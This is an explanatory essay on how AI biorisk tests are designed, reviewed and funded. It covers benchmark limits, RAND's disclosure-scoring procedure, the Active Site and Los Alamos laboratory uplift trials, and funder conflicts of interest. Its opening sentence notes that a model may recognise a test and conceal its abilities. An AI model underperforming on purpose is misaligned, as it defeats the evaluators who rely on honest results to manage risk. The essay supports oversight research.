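Benchmark scores can also be too low because a model may recognise the test and conceal what it can do, as SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* explains. SecureBio, a nonprofit that writes some of the best-known virology benchmarks, acknowledges in its *2025 in Review* that nobody yet knows how scores translate into changes in real-world risk. Refusals are no better a guide to risk. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a model's tendency to refuse requests poorly predicted how risky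 its protein designs were.

Some benchmarks have also become too easy. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish one model from another, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. More easy questions would therefore have little value, while harder ones would be more informative and probably more hazardous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that existing tests do little to address sceptics' view that the main obstacles to misuse are physical.

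Benchmarks can still be worth running. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of model refusals, points out that uplift studies are too slow and expensive to replace benchmarks. Even if a benchmark score estimates risk poorly, it may be a good reason to commission an uplift study. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reported an estimate that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model proves dangerous, governments may therefore have only a few months to prepare before anyone can download something similar, and a thorough study could easily take longer.

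### RAND's procedure

In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (October 2025), Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues present the procedure they developed for deciding whether the Meselson Center should publish hazardous findings from its own research. They hope other institutions will adapt it. The procedure deals only with information, so a study can qualify for review even if nobody handles a biological agent. It therefore suits AI tests better than the US policy of July 2026 does.

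The principal investigator completes the Part I form, which has 10 questions and usually takes less than 30 minutes, while drafting the proposal. The investigator first considers whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or worsen an existing one. If the answer is no, the investigator skips the remaining hazard questions. If the answer is yes or maybe, the investigator describes the information, the harm it could cause, who might exploit it and how severe the harm would be, then proposes precautions and a plan for sharing the results. A separate section covers the benefits, including any that people would lose if the center cancelled the study or restricted its findings.

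Managers read the form alongside the proposal. They can approve the project, require precautions or stop work until the precautions are in place. In difficult cases they can convene RAND's independent reviewers, a group of internal and external experts. (RAND's official name for this group is the same as that of the committees required by US policy, but its members only give advice.)

Every approved project then needs a Part II form, due within eight weeks of the start and no later than the project's midpoint. By then the team should have a clearer idea of what it is producing. The form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team describes the hazards in more detail, then rates the likelihood of the risks in four answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Six more questions cover how consequences could be managed, such as whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to those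 responsible. Four of these produce the consequence score, which runs from 1 (negligible impact) to 5 (catastrophic impact).

The likelihood scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), where the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out seven probability ranges for US intelligence analysts. RAND merged the lowest two and the highest two, so a score of 1 covers up to 20%, 2 covers 20–45%, 3 covers 45–55%, 4 covers 55–80%, and 5 covers anything higher.

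To reach a recommendation, the center averages the four likelihood scores and the four consequence scores, converts each average into an "anchored" score, and finds the matching cell on the grid. Each cell belongs to one of four risk groups, and each group has a recommended outcome:

| Risk group | Should the research go ahead? | What happens to the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | No restrictions |
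| Intermediate | Yes | Publish them without hazardous information, such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Yes | Do not release them publicly; share them only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | No | None should exist |

In RAND's example, a study with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls in the intermediate risk group, so the center would publish the results but withhold the methods and sensitive data. The risk group is the main consideration, but managers can depart from the recommendation after reading the written answers.

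When the project ends, and before anything is published, the team completes both forms again. Managers compare the new answers with the old ones, look for unexpected hazards and agree with the investigator on what to release. Most teams can copy much of their earlier text, so the second round takes less time.

### An illustration

This study and its scores are invented. A research centre wants to recruit 80 people with no laboratory training and have them attempt a routine exercise with a harmless bacterium. Half would use a chatbot whose biosecurity safeguards the developer has removed, and half would have only the internet. The developer has agreed to keep strict safeguards on the public version if the chatbot group succeeds at least twice as often as the internet-only group.

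On Part I, the investigator answers "maybe" to the opening question because, although the exercise is harmless, the transcripts could show which advice gets novices past difficulties that also arise in dangerous work. The investigator lists the marking guide and the altered model as further hazards, and names lone novices as the people most likely to benefit from them. The study's benefits include a better-informed release decision and evidence about whether chatbots can teach laboratory technique. The team will leave the model on the developer's computers and store the transcripts offline, and managers approve the study on condition that it takes these precautions.

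The team completes Part II in the sixth week, when 20 participants have finished. The chatbot has proved unusually good at explaining why an experiment failed. The investigator gives likelihood scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3, and consequence scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2. If anchoring leaves these averages unchanged, the study falls in the same cell as RAND's example. The centre would publish the success rates but withhold the transcripts, the marking guide and the details of the exercise.

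This outcome protects the most hazardous material, but other scientists could not tell whether the exercise was a good proxy for dangerous work or whether the internet group had a fair chance. The scores do not reflect this drawback. The study remains useful for the release decision, because the developer has seen everything and can act on the result, but it loses much of its value for everyone else, as AISI's laboratory findings did when AISI published them without the details.

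Suppose almost everyone in the chatbot group eventually succeeds. The team might then raise its scores when it repeats the forms, and the managers could decide to share the results only with the developer and a government agency. Repeating the assessment would be useful because nobody could have known this result in the sixth week.

Managers use the written answers on Part I to decide whether to start a study, but scoring does not happen until Part II. In the illustration, the team already had 20 transcripts by the sixth week, so a recommendation not to conduct the research would have come too late to prevent them. For AI tests, it would be safer to score a provisional Part II before approval and revise it later.

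### What the grid can hide

The grid is meant to approximate expected harm:

Expected harm = (probability of misuse) × (harm if misuse occurs)

If two studies could each lead to a million deaths through misuse, with probabilities of 0.01% and 1%, their expected harms are 100 and 10,000 deaths. Both get a likelihood score of 1 and the same consequence score, so they land in the same cell. A third study with a probability of 15%, and so 150,000 expected deaths, would land there too. Yet the scale has a separate score for probabilities between 45% and 55%, a difference that hardly ever matters.

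Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with the same pair of probabilities. They cite Louis Anthony Cox's 2008 critique of risk matrices and recommend treating the grid as only one view of a study's risk. They worry most about the corner for unlikely but severe events, where threats of little concern can end up in the intermediate group. For these cases they suggest calculating expected harm directly and comparing the study with other unlikely but grave events.

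This is good advice, but most AI tests that raise serious concern about biological misuse belong near that corner, because the chance that any one study leads to an attack is small and the possible harm is enormous. The grid is therefore least informative for the studies that most need review. It's still useful for setting aside projects that pose no real hazard, which are probably the majority.

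Averaging can also hide an alarming score among reassuring ones. A team that gives scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 gets an average of 2, so a reviewer who read only the final score would miss the 5.

The individual scores are also hard to justify. Atanda and colleagues argue that open publication can be dangerous, and describe how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started a biological weapons programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory, but the attack it was preparing never happened. One reviewer could cite this case to show that malicious people read journals, and another to show that reading them isn't enough, so the two could defend scores several points apart.

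The consequence scores may be weaker still. Atanda and colleagues accept that questions about detecting or tracing misuse may be beyond a research team's expertise and allow "I don't know" as an answer. Managers are supposed to examine these answers more closely, but they may not have the expertise either.

### Who scores the study, and who decides?

Researchers assess their own projects, although they usually want to carry them out and publish the results. Even an honest researcher may not see the danger. If Sean Ekins had completed Part I before using his company's AI model to design toxic molecules, he might have answered "no" to the opening question. But he would have had to consider it, and someone else would have read his answer.

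RAND's procedure provides some protection against this. Managers must agree with a "no" before the project can proceed, Part II must be answered for every approved project, and the final assessment gives managers another chance to spot a hazard. These checks work only if the managers know enough to disagree. An institution could add a stronger check by having a second person score the study independently and discussing any large differences between the scores.

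The assessment of benefits is much less structured. The investigator describes them in writing, but nobody scores them, so an essential study and a pointless one can receive the same recommendation. Atanda and colleagues would reply that managers weigh the written benefits alongside the risk group. That is better than inventing a score for scientific value, but the decision is hard to check because two managers could read the same forms and reach opposite conclusions without breaking a rule.

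The final decision also stays inside the center. Managers choose whether to convene the independent reviewers and whether to follow their advice. They have good reason to be careful, since a leak would damage RAND's reputation, but they also have an interest in completing funded projects and publishing notable results. Atanda and colleagues recognise that self-regulation can fall short. They recommend appointing an official or committee to monitor compliance, recording decisions and the reasons for them, and considering whether to publish anonymised case summaries or statistics. Publishing these would help a great deal, because outsiders could see how often the center restricts its findings and whether it ever stops a study.

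The framework's developers tested its questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND's own projects. These trials can show whether researchers understand the forms and complete them in a reasonable time, but not whether a high score predicts misuse. Misuse is so rare that no institution could collect enough cases to find out.

Despite these faults, the forms are much better than having no procedure. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a biosecurity expert explained that government contractors use classification guides to decide which findings to keep secret, and wanted guidelines for researchers outside government too. Another expert complained that secrecy had made it surprisingly difficult even to define the problems they were trying to solve. A good procedure has to prevent both careless publication and needless secrecy, and RAND's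 at least offers options between full publication and full secrecy.

### Estimating expected harm directly

An institution can estimate probabilities instead of sorting them into bands. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how to turn an AI test result into an estimate of risk. Its six-part model starts with the number of people who might have the necessary skills. It then accounts for how many could succeed, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths that would result.

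Righetti considered an AI system that raised the share of science graduates able to do certain demanding virology work by 10 percentage points and also helped with planning an attack. He estimated that the system would raise the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, adding about 12,000 expected deaths annually. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar figures, with medians of 0.1% without the system and 0.6% with it.

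All four of these probabilities would score 1 on RAND's scale, as would 13%, the upper end of Righetti's 90% range for the riskier scenario. The comparison is inexact because Righetti estimates the risk from all lone attackers in a year, while RAND scores the findings of one study. But it shows that a score could stay the same even when the risk rises enough to affect a release decision.

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. In the riskier scenario, expected deaths range from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. A single figure from this model could look more precise than it is, and a manager who wanted a particular answer could adjust the assumptions to get it. But the assumptions are visible, so a critic who believes fewer people would attempt an attack can change that number and see how the estimate changes. RAND's averages make it harder to find the source of a disagreement.

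This approach is harder to apply to a decision about publication. Suppose the research centre in the illustration estimates that releasing its transcripts would raise the annual chance of an attack by one in a million, and that an attack would kill a million people on average. The expected harm is one death a year, which the benefits of better safeguards might easily outweigh. If the true increase is one in 10,000, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year and the decision probably changes. Nobody has the evidence to choose between those figures with confidence. The calculation would still be useful, because the managers would know that their decision depended on the size of the increase and could ask several people to estimate it separately.

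To automate part of the process, *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a metric that would convert a model's open-ended answers into an estimate of real-world risk, so that evaluators could keep up with frequent model releases. Automation would make the estimates cheaper and more consistent, but it wouldn't fill the gaps in knowledge about attackers.

### Outside reviewers and safer alternatives

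Outside reviewers could reduce the conflict of interest, but they have biases of their own. At the National Academies workshop on computational biology, a speaker named Diggans described the review of a report on a pilot project by Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience. The reviewers' opinions varied widely, reflecting each reviewer's tolerance for risk. Such a process can give the most cautious reviewers too much influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards, so that reviewers would have to explain and defend their objections.

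Outside reviewers can ask for changes instead of rejecting a study. After the H5N1 dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to scrutinize papers on dual-use research more closely. Michael Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the committee had asked authors to make changes but had not rejected a paper on safety or security grounds. Early changes may solve most problems, or the committee may be reluctant to reject papers. For AI tests, a reasonable compromise would be to let outside reviewers record a dissent that managers must answer in writing, without giving any one reviewer a veto.

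Atanda and colleagues also mention a more ambitious proposal by Snyder and colleagues for an independent authority that would advise researchers, receive reports of mistakes without automatically punishing people, and impose stronger measures when necessary. This authority would be less exposed to the pressures on any one research centre. It would also see many more cases, so it could learn which precautions work.

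Reviewers can sometimes weigh a study without putting a number on its risk, by comparing it with safer ways of achieving the same purpose. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), written to help funders review proposals, makes this comparison a central requirement. Before supporting research on agents that could cause widespread harm, a funder should have assurances of substantial near-term public health benefits and evidence that no safer research could achieve the same ends. Funders should also consider whether another method could produce similar information, and whether the same money could produce similar benefits if spent differently.

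NTI has not yet finished its guidance for purely computational research and for now refers funders to other guidelines. But its comparison works just as well for AI tests. In the illustration, reviewers could ask whether an exercise less closely related to dangerous work would answer the developer's question, or whether existing transcripts already do. They could also ask how much the strict safeguards would inconvenience legitimate users. If the inconvenience is small, the developer can keep the safeguards and skip the study.

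## How were trials of AI help in real laboratories designed and overseen?

Few teams have put novices in a real laboratory to measure how much AI helps them, so reviewers have little experience to draw on. The largest published trial, run by Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, resembles the invented study above. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

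The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help novices with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to test this without letting anyone make a dangerous virus.

### What each overseer protected

Active Site used a commercial IRB, Advarra, to protect the participants. Advarra approved the protocol and every amendment. The participants were beginners in a working laboratory, and the researchers recorded their searches and their conversations with AI. Participants gave written consent and could withdraw without losing pay for time worked. They also earned a bonus for finishing, which an IRB would normally examine because a large bonus can keep people in a study they would rather leave.

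The review board had to protect only the trial's participants. The rules that US boards generally follow tell them not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a research risk, so a board could properly approve a trial whose transcripts would help an attacker.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that an institutional biosafety committee approved the protocol and protected people in and around the laboratory, and that trained safety officers watched the participants throughout.

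To protect the conclusions, the researchers publicly registered their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew which group each participant belonged to. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and couriers mixed the groups' samples before anyone scored them. Preregistration makes later changes visible, though it doesn't prevent them. After the trial ended, the team cut the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little material for the original mark to be realistic. The change would look suspicious if the team had already known how each group had done.

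The advisory board was there to protect the public. Its ten members, including two funders' representatives, had expertise in biosecurity, virology and national security. They advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorized publication. No other body was responsible for judging whether the findings could help someone cause harm.

### What the participants did

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About half were from biological fields, so many probably knew some of the theory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

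All participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempt five tasks, three of which formed the core of the trial. Staff set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, but they could not ask anyone for help or study at home.

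The 77 novices in the AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Participants could use the models only during sessions, on devices that the study supplied. The researchers logged this use to collect data, and they could also have used the logs to identify anyone who asked about something dangerous.

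The materials were harmless. Participants did not use the product of one task in the next, so nobody worked through a continuous process from start to finish.

### What the trial found

The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
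| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gave no evidence that AI helped people complete the whole set.

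The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% with AI, 63% without). These results are only suggestive, because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

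They also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range, which runs from a moderate hindrance to a substantial benefit. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

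When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. These results are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because the same people attempted the steps and anyone who failed an early step could not complete the later ones.

### Why the trial could miss a real effect

The researchers sized the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested, and only nine people completed all three. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead of the internet group.

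The team later calculated how likely the trial was to detect an effect of AI, given how rarely the internet group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, or 73% if AI had tripled the odds. The trial therefore had too little statistical power to support the claim that AI gives no help.

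The trial was too small to detect a doubling, but its results do count against a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold improvement as their example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The 95% confidence interval for completing all three tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, so a fivefold improvement is very unlikely for these participants and models.

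The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed interpreted the results in roughly this way. After learning them, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. In their view, even a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only roughly double the risk, because an attacker has to overcome many other obstacles. These are only opinions, but they suggest that the effects the trial could have missed matter less than the effect its results made seem unlikely.

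### Why novices may have got less help than the models could give

The trial measured how much help these novices got from the models, which may be less than the models could provide. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, and the other group became more convinced that it would have.

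Heavier model use did not predict success at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyse, but it did predict success in UK AISI's own laboratory studies. Neither finding shows the effect of heavier use, because determined people may use a model more and also work harder, while others may use it more because they are struggling.

The models' mistakes also affected the results. Many people had started the DNA task with unworkable choices, so Rodriguez and colleagues calculate that the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, about double what the original count implied. They also found that the 2025 models were much worse at handling poorly written questions than 2026 models are. Novices ask many such questions, so a repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift.

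Hong and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The trial is best understood as measuring how inexperienced people performed with mid-2025 models over eight weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, was much smaller. Ten employees attempted its three-day exercise. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The laboratory's Human Subjects Review Board approved the design before anyone enrolled, and the participants gave written consent.

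According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, three of the five people with AI completed the exercise on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had completed it. A chemical test then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. Because each group had only five people, one person's result changes the group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

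Staff also helped people who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to question the model. This let everyone continue and let the team observe more of the exercise, but it made the comparison harder to interpret because some of the control group's success may have been due to the staff's help.

The Los Alamos exercise was too easy, the opposite problem to Active Site's core tasks. Most people could finish it without AI, which left little room for AI to improve the success rate. The researchers suggest making future exercises harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. Time limits are easy to defend, but mislabelled samples would need more care because the researchers would be deceiving beginners about what they were handling. An IRB should ask whether the label could hide a hazard and when participants would learn the truth.

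The team came to doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical significance, and recommended watching closely how AI changes people's behaviour. This worked well in their own preparations, when a model with vision and speech, used in an early version of the study, often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers suggested that developers might limit misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment, although this would also hamper students and scientists.

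Vaccaro and colleagues would disagree about significance, and their argument is stronger when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. Closely observing ten people can show how a model helps or misleads them, but ten people are too few to show whether it raises the success rate from 5% to 15%. Close observation is more useful for choosing the tasks and measurements in a larger trial.

The Los Alamos researchers also recommend formal review when the law may not require it, as with human research without federal funding. Active Site funded its trial with private grants and sought IRB approval anyway. The Los Alamos researchers describe no counterpart to Active Site's advisory board. Their small pilot probably needed less scrutiny before publication, but an IRB would not have been the right body to provide it.

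### What has followed

No newer laboratory trial of comparable size appears to have been published by early December 2026. In a September review, Chan and colleagues still relied on Active Site's trial for evidence on laboratory uplift, and contrasted it with the computer-based study in which novices gained much more from AI.

AI developers have published more about written tests than about laboratory work. In *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, credited only Anthropic with a trial involving people. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing attack plans, with or without an Anthropic model whose safeguards the company had removed. OpenAI had run a 100-person study with its older GPT-4 model, but that study also involved written answers. Hong and colleagues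 cite an earlier hands-on study by Anthropic as one of several pilots that had ten or fewer participants or used short tasks. OpenAI's laboratory benchmark of November 2026 tests AI agents, not people.

UK AISI withheld the success rates from its laboratory studies and did not describe their oversight. As a result, readers can examine in detail a trial that found little uplift, but they know almost nothing about studies that a government institute considers evidence of meaningful help. Withholding those details may be justified, but if institutions regularly publish reassuring trials in full and worrying ones in outline, the public evidence will make AI look less helpful than it is.

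Nearly all the laboratory evidence also concerns novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the Active Site trial, wants researchers to begin piloting studies with expert teams. These would be harder to oversee, because experts working on an open-ended design problem might discover something dangerous even if the problem looks harmless at the start, while a novice copying an established procedure is unlikely to.

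### Safe tasks and valid conclusions

The Los Alamos researchers put safety first in choosing a task. The materials must be harmless, and no likely mistake should turn them into something hazardous. After safety, they require that few people can complete the task without AI and that it represents what a malicious person would have to do. Overseers will often have to choose between making the task safe and making it representative.

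Active Site gave up some realism for safety by using a virus in its trial that cannot reproduce by itself. This virus is generally easier to make than influenza, so novices who fail to make it would probably also fail at a harder task under the same conditions. But if most of them succeed, that would not show that they could also manage the harder task.

But the trial's conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified the DNA task. It also allowed only 156 hours and banned outside help, whereas a determined attacker could spend months and recruit a friend. No single adjustment can convert the 5% completion rate into an attacker's chance of success.

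Separating the tasks created a similar problem. It limited what participants learned, because nobody practised taking the product of one stage into the next. But it also meant the trial could not test whether joining the stages is where a novice most needs help with planning, or where bad advice does the most damage. Separate tasks did show where people failed. In a continuous process, someone who failed at the first stage would have provided no data on the later ones.

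Reviewers could recover some of what is lost without adding much danger. Participants could plan a complete process on paper but carry out only unrelated parts of it. Experts could then judge whether the plan fits together, although the best plans would need protection. Alternatively, participants could connect the stages of a process that has no counterpart in weapons work, though researchers would have to validate this task like any other proxy.

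Overseers should also consider who takes part, because a laboratory trial gives participants practical experience. The published eligibility rules for Active Site's trial covered age, availability, English and laboratory experience, but mentioned no background check. That seems reasonable for a trial of skills that universities routinely teach. It would be harder to defend if the tasks were closer to weapons work or the participants were already experts.

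### Review takes time, and models keep changing

Active Site's last session was in August 2025, and the results appeared almost six months later. By then developers had released newer models. METR counted four launches of leading models during the trial, and notes that a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it.

Even without IRB review, the trial would have finished too late to inform most release decisions, and its participants would have had less protection. It occupied a team of four for more than a year, and besides getting ethics approval they had to design tasks, recruit participants and run the laboratory. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark.

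METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on each model. If a trial revealed a danger, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, as METR acknowledges, so its developers would need the evidence before release.

Reviewers could speed up repeated trials by approving a standing protocol. The IRB and the biosafety committee would examine the tasks once, then review only changes, such as a new model or a different group of participants. Adding a model takes little extra work once participants are in place. The advisory board would have to reconsider more than the other two bodies, because the same harmless exercise can produce more revealing transcripts with a better model.

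Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes could host secure preregistration, with independent experts checking the methods before data collection begins. This would record researchers' plans without publishing a sensitive design. It would add a review stage, but researchers might rather learn of a flaw before spending $1.9 million than afterward.

They also propose a statistical model that would predict uplift from a new AI system's benchmark scores, so that researchers could reserve human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. Such a model would have to learn from many trials that used different AI systems, and so far there has been one large laboratory trial. The Los Alamos researchers' suggestion is more practical. They would find the exact points where AI changed the outcome and turn those into a benchmark. Rodriguez and colleagues have already identified some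 of these points. A benchmark built on them would not show whether a novice could carry out good advice.

### What should an advisory board disclose?

Active Site disclosed more about its board than many institutions would. It named all ten members and described their role, and Hong and colleagues stated which funders had seats. But the published lists don't give the members' employers or identify the funders' representatives, and they spell one surname differently, so a reader checking for conflicts of interest would have to look for those details elsewhere.

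A board that authorizes publication should at least disclose its members' employers and relevant financial interests, who appointed them, and whether it can refuse publication or only advise against it. The word "authorized" suggests that Active Site's board could have refused, but the published accounts do not explain how it reached decisions or what would have happened if members had disagreed.

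The people who judged the risks of publishing had also advised on the trial's design. Their knowledge of the trial was useful, but they may have been reluctant to conclude that a study they had helped shape was too dangerous to publish. A board could reduce this problem by giving some publication votes to people who had no part in the design.

Boards need to be more careful about giving reasons, because a detailed explanation of why a result is dangerous can become an information hazard. They can still describe their reasoning in general terms. For a trial like this one, the board could explain in a paragraph whether it considered the tasks, the transcripts and the altered models separately, which kinds of material it withheld, and whether it asked for changes to the paper. Readers would then know whether "authorized publication" meant a serious review or a quick reading of the final draft.

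The record should also include dissent. NSABB's public 12 to 6 vote count on Fouchier's H5N1 paper showed that a third of the members voting had objected, without revealing anything about the virus. An AI trial's board could also publish its vote count. Members might speak less freely if their individual votes were public, and some could face harassment, so their names can stay private. If the objection concerns a sensitive detail, the dissenting members could explain it in writing to a government body.

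The board's decision was fairly easy because the trial found little uplift. If a quarter of the AI group had completed the core tasks, the board would have faced pressure both to publish an important warning and to keep it quiet. It would have been better placed to decide if it had agreed before the first session which results to release in full, which to summarise and whom to tell first about a serious danger.

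## What influence do funders and AI companies have over the tests?

Two of the ten people on Active Site's advisory board represented organisations that had helped pay for the trial: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Participants used models from three of the Forum's four founders, so the Forum had a say in whether the public would see a test of its own members' products.

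Funders and companies can influence a test by choosing the question, supplying the AI model, sitting on an oversight board, or approving publication. Different organisations often hold these powers, even within one study. Control over publication is the hardest for outsiders to check, because they have no sign that an unpublished result exists.

### The funding of the Active Site trial

A third funder, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, gave the trial a grant. The researchers consulted funders on parts of the design, but according to Hong and colleagues the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. Staff from six AI companies, including the three that made the models, helped with design and operations. Some of that help was probably unavoidable, because the models ran without safety classifiers and outside researchers usually need the developer's cooperation to switch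 these off.

The funders had a more formal role in publication. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, published in June 2025 shortly before the trial began, an "independent advisory board" would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. However, two of the board's ten members represent funders, so it is not independent of them. Those two members could not have blocked a paper by majority vote, but either could have if the board required unanimity. Active Site has not published the board's voting rules.

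There are good reasons to give a funder a seat. The Forum's staff know what AI companies already test, so they can judge which findings would change a company's decision. They can also warn developers quickly if a trial reveals a danger. Sentinel Bio's staff know biosecurity and may notice a hazard that AI specialists would miss. Funders also share responsibility if a study they paid for causes harm, so they can reasonably want a say.

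But a finding of large uplift could have cost the Forum's members a lot of money, through stricter safeguards, delayed releases or new laws. Information hazards make this conflict of interest harder to manage than in most fields, because a funder who wants to bury a result can always cite the risk of misuse. A funder who fears bad publicity and one who sincerely fears misuse would both ask the researchers to withhold the result, and outsiders could not tell them apart. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that exists to prevent pandemics, has different incentives. It might welcome an alarming result because the result supports its cause, or it might be too cautious about releasing one.

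There is no evidence that the funders changed the trial's findings, and preregistration and blinded scoring would have made that difficult. The disclosure could have been clearer, though. Hong and colleagues list the grants in their acknowledgements and the funders' board seats in their methods, but their competing interests statement, which covers only the authors, declares none. A reader who checked only that statement would not learn that the industry had a seat on the board.

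A simple improvement would be to let funders' representatives advise on hazards and then leave before the vote. The board would keep their expertise, although some funders might be less willing to pay for a study they could not stop.

### Who pays for the other tests?

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million from its founding members and several philanthropies. The fund has supported two biology benchmarks, SecureBio's 322-question Virology Capabilities Test and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats by Nemesys Insights, the firm that later worked with Amazon on its uplift study. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 more projects, worth over $5 million in total, including SecureBio's work on tests for AI agents.

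Philanthropies fund many of the same evaluators. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant, recommended by Open Philanthropy, to measure how well a team of experts would do on the virology test. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since given SecureBio a multi-year grant.

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) introduce *ABC-Bench*, a benchmark of three biological tasks for AI agents. They thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed "additional collaborator organizations" for funding. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested their own models on the benchmark, so readers have good reason to ask whether AI companies also helped pay for it. The authors considered the risk that publishing would draw attention to dangerous uses, and they left out the prompt for the most sensitive task.

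Governments also pay for tests. The European Commission's AI Office has chosen a consortium that includes SecureBio to develop evaluations of biological threats, and SecureBio (2026) reports an earlier award from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio also does projects for AI companies and licenses its evaluations to several of them. Having several sources of funding makes it less dependent on any one, but some of its income still comes from companies whose models it tests. NTI, which convenes evaluators and writes guidance for funders, has also received money from OpenAI, for a project on sharing information about AI-related biological threats, according to Scientific American.

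### What do funders ask of researchers?

A funder can shape the evidence by limiting which models researchers study, even if it never sees the results. In the first round of the AI Safety Fund, researchers could study only models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This avoided the difficulty of giving outsiders access to unreleased models, but the results would come too late to inform the original decision to release.

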